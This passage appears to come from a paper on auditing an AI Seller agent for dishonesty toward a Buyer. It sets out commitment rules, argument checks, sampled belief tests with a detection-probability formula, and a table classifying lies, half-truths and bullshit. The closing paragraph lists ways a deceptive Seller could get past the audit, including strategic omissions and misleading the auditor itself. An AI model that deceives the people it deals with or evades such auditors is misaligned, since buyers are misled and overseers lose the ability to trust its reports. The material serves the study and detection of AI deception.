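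5. A promise must name the tool or scheduler that will carry it out. Only the Buyer, or someone it has authorised, may release the Seller.

The second question in rule 4 keeps the Seller from escaping every challenge by hedging or implying a claim. On the account in *The Lying-Misleading Distinction*, speakers who hedge or imply a claim must still say why they *think* it is true. A marketplace can adopt the questions as rules even though Pepp disputes that account of lying.

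The argument check starts when the two sides dispute a claim. The auditor takes a copy of the Seller without the sales instruction, asks it for arguments for and against the claim, and looks for an argument that the Seller omitted and that would have changed the Buyer's conclusion.

The belief tests cover a random sample of messages and every claim that turned out to be false. The auditor asks neutral questions, then varies the Buyer's knowledge and the Seller's incentive to test for intention. Sampling works against habitual liars but not against an occasional lie. If the auditor tests 5% of messages and catches half of the lies among them, the chance of catching at least one of k lies is

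1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)^k

if the tests are independent. That comes to about 40% for 20 lies and 92% for 100. A probe's flag should lead only to more questions, because most flags are wrong when lies are rare.

The table shows how the specification classifies the four sentences if the Seller has read the report, wants the sale and has no data on lifetimes.

| Sentence | Ledger | Argument check | Belief test | Verdict |
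|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The batch meets the limit" | Unproven at first, violated when the report arrives | The Seller's own arguments defeat the claim | Low credence, and the claim mostly disappears once the sale is certain | Lie |
| "388 of 400 units passed" | Fulfilled, but rule 3 forces an answer about the limit | The Seller left out that 3% is over the limit | The Seller believes the sentence, and adds the limit when it has nothing to gain | Half-truth |
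| "These units will last ten years" | Truth open for ten years, grounds violated within a day | No reply to the objection that nobody has tested the units for long | A stable credence near the middle | Bullshit |
| "I will send the full report by Friday 17:00" | Empty if the Seller has no scheduler, otherwise open until Friday | Not needed | A copy reports whether it expects to send the report | Depends on Friday, and a lie only if the Seller never meant to send it |

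If the Seller had misread the contract, the Seller's first sentence would have the same ledger entry and a high credence. The Buyer would therefore get compensation, and the auditor would record an error. If the Seller's answers about lifetimes were unstable, the belief entry for the third sentence would stay blank, but the missing grounds would still be a violation.

Some dishonesty will get through. A lie that happens to be true will go undetected unless it falls within the sample. A half-truth can succeed on any subject the contract doesn't mention, because the Buyer won't know to ask. For example, the Seller could omit that the 12 failures all had the same dangerous fault. Genuine evidence can go out of date, for instance if the Seller swaps some units after the test. A Seller that misleads the auditor as well as the Buyer can lie safely about facts that leave no record. If it writes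 "Another buyer has offered more", the ledger can only mark the claim as unproven, and the Buyer has to decide whether to believe it.
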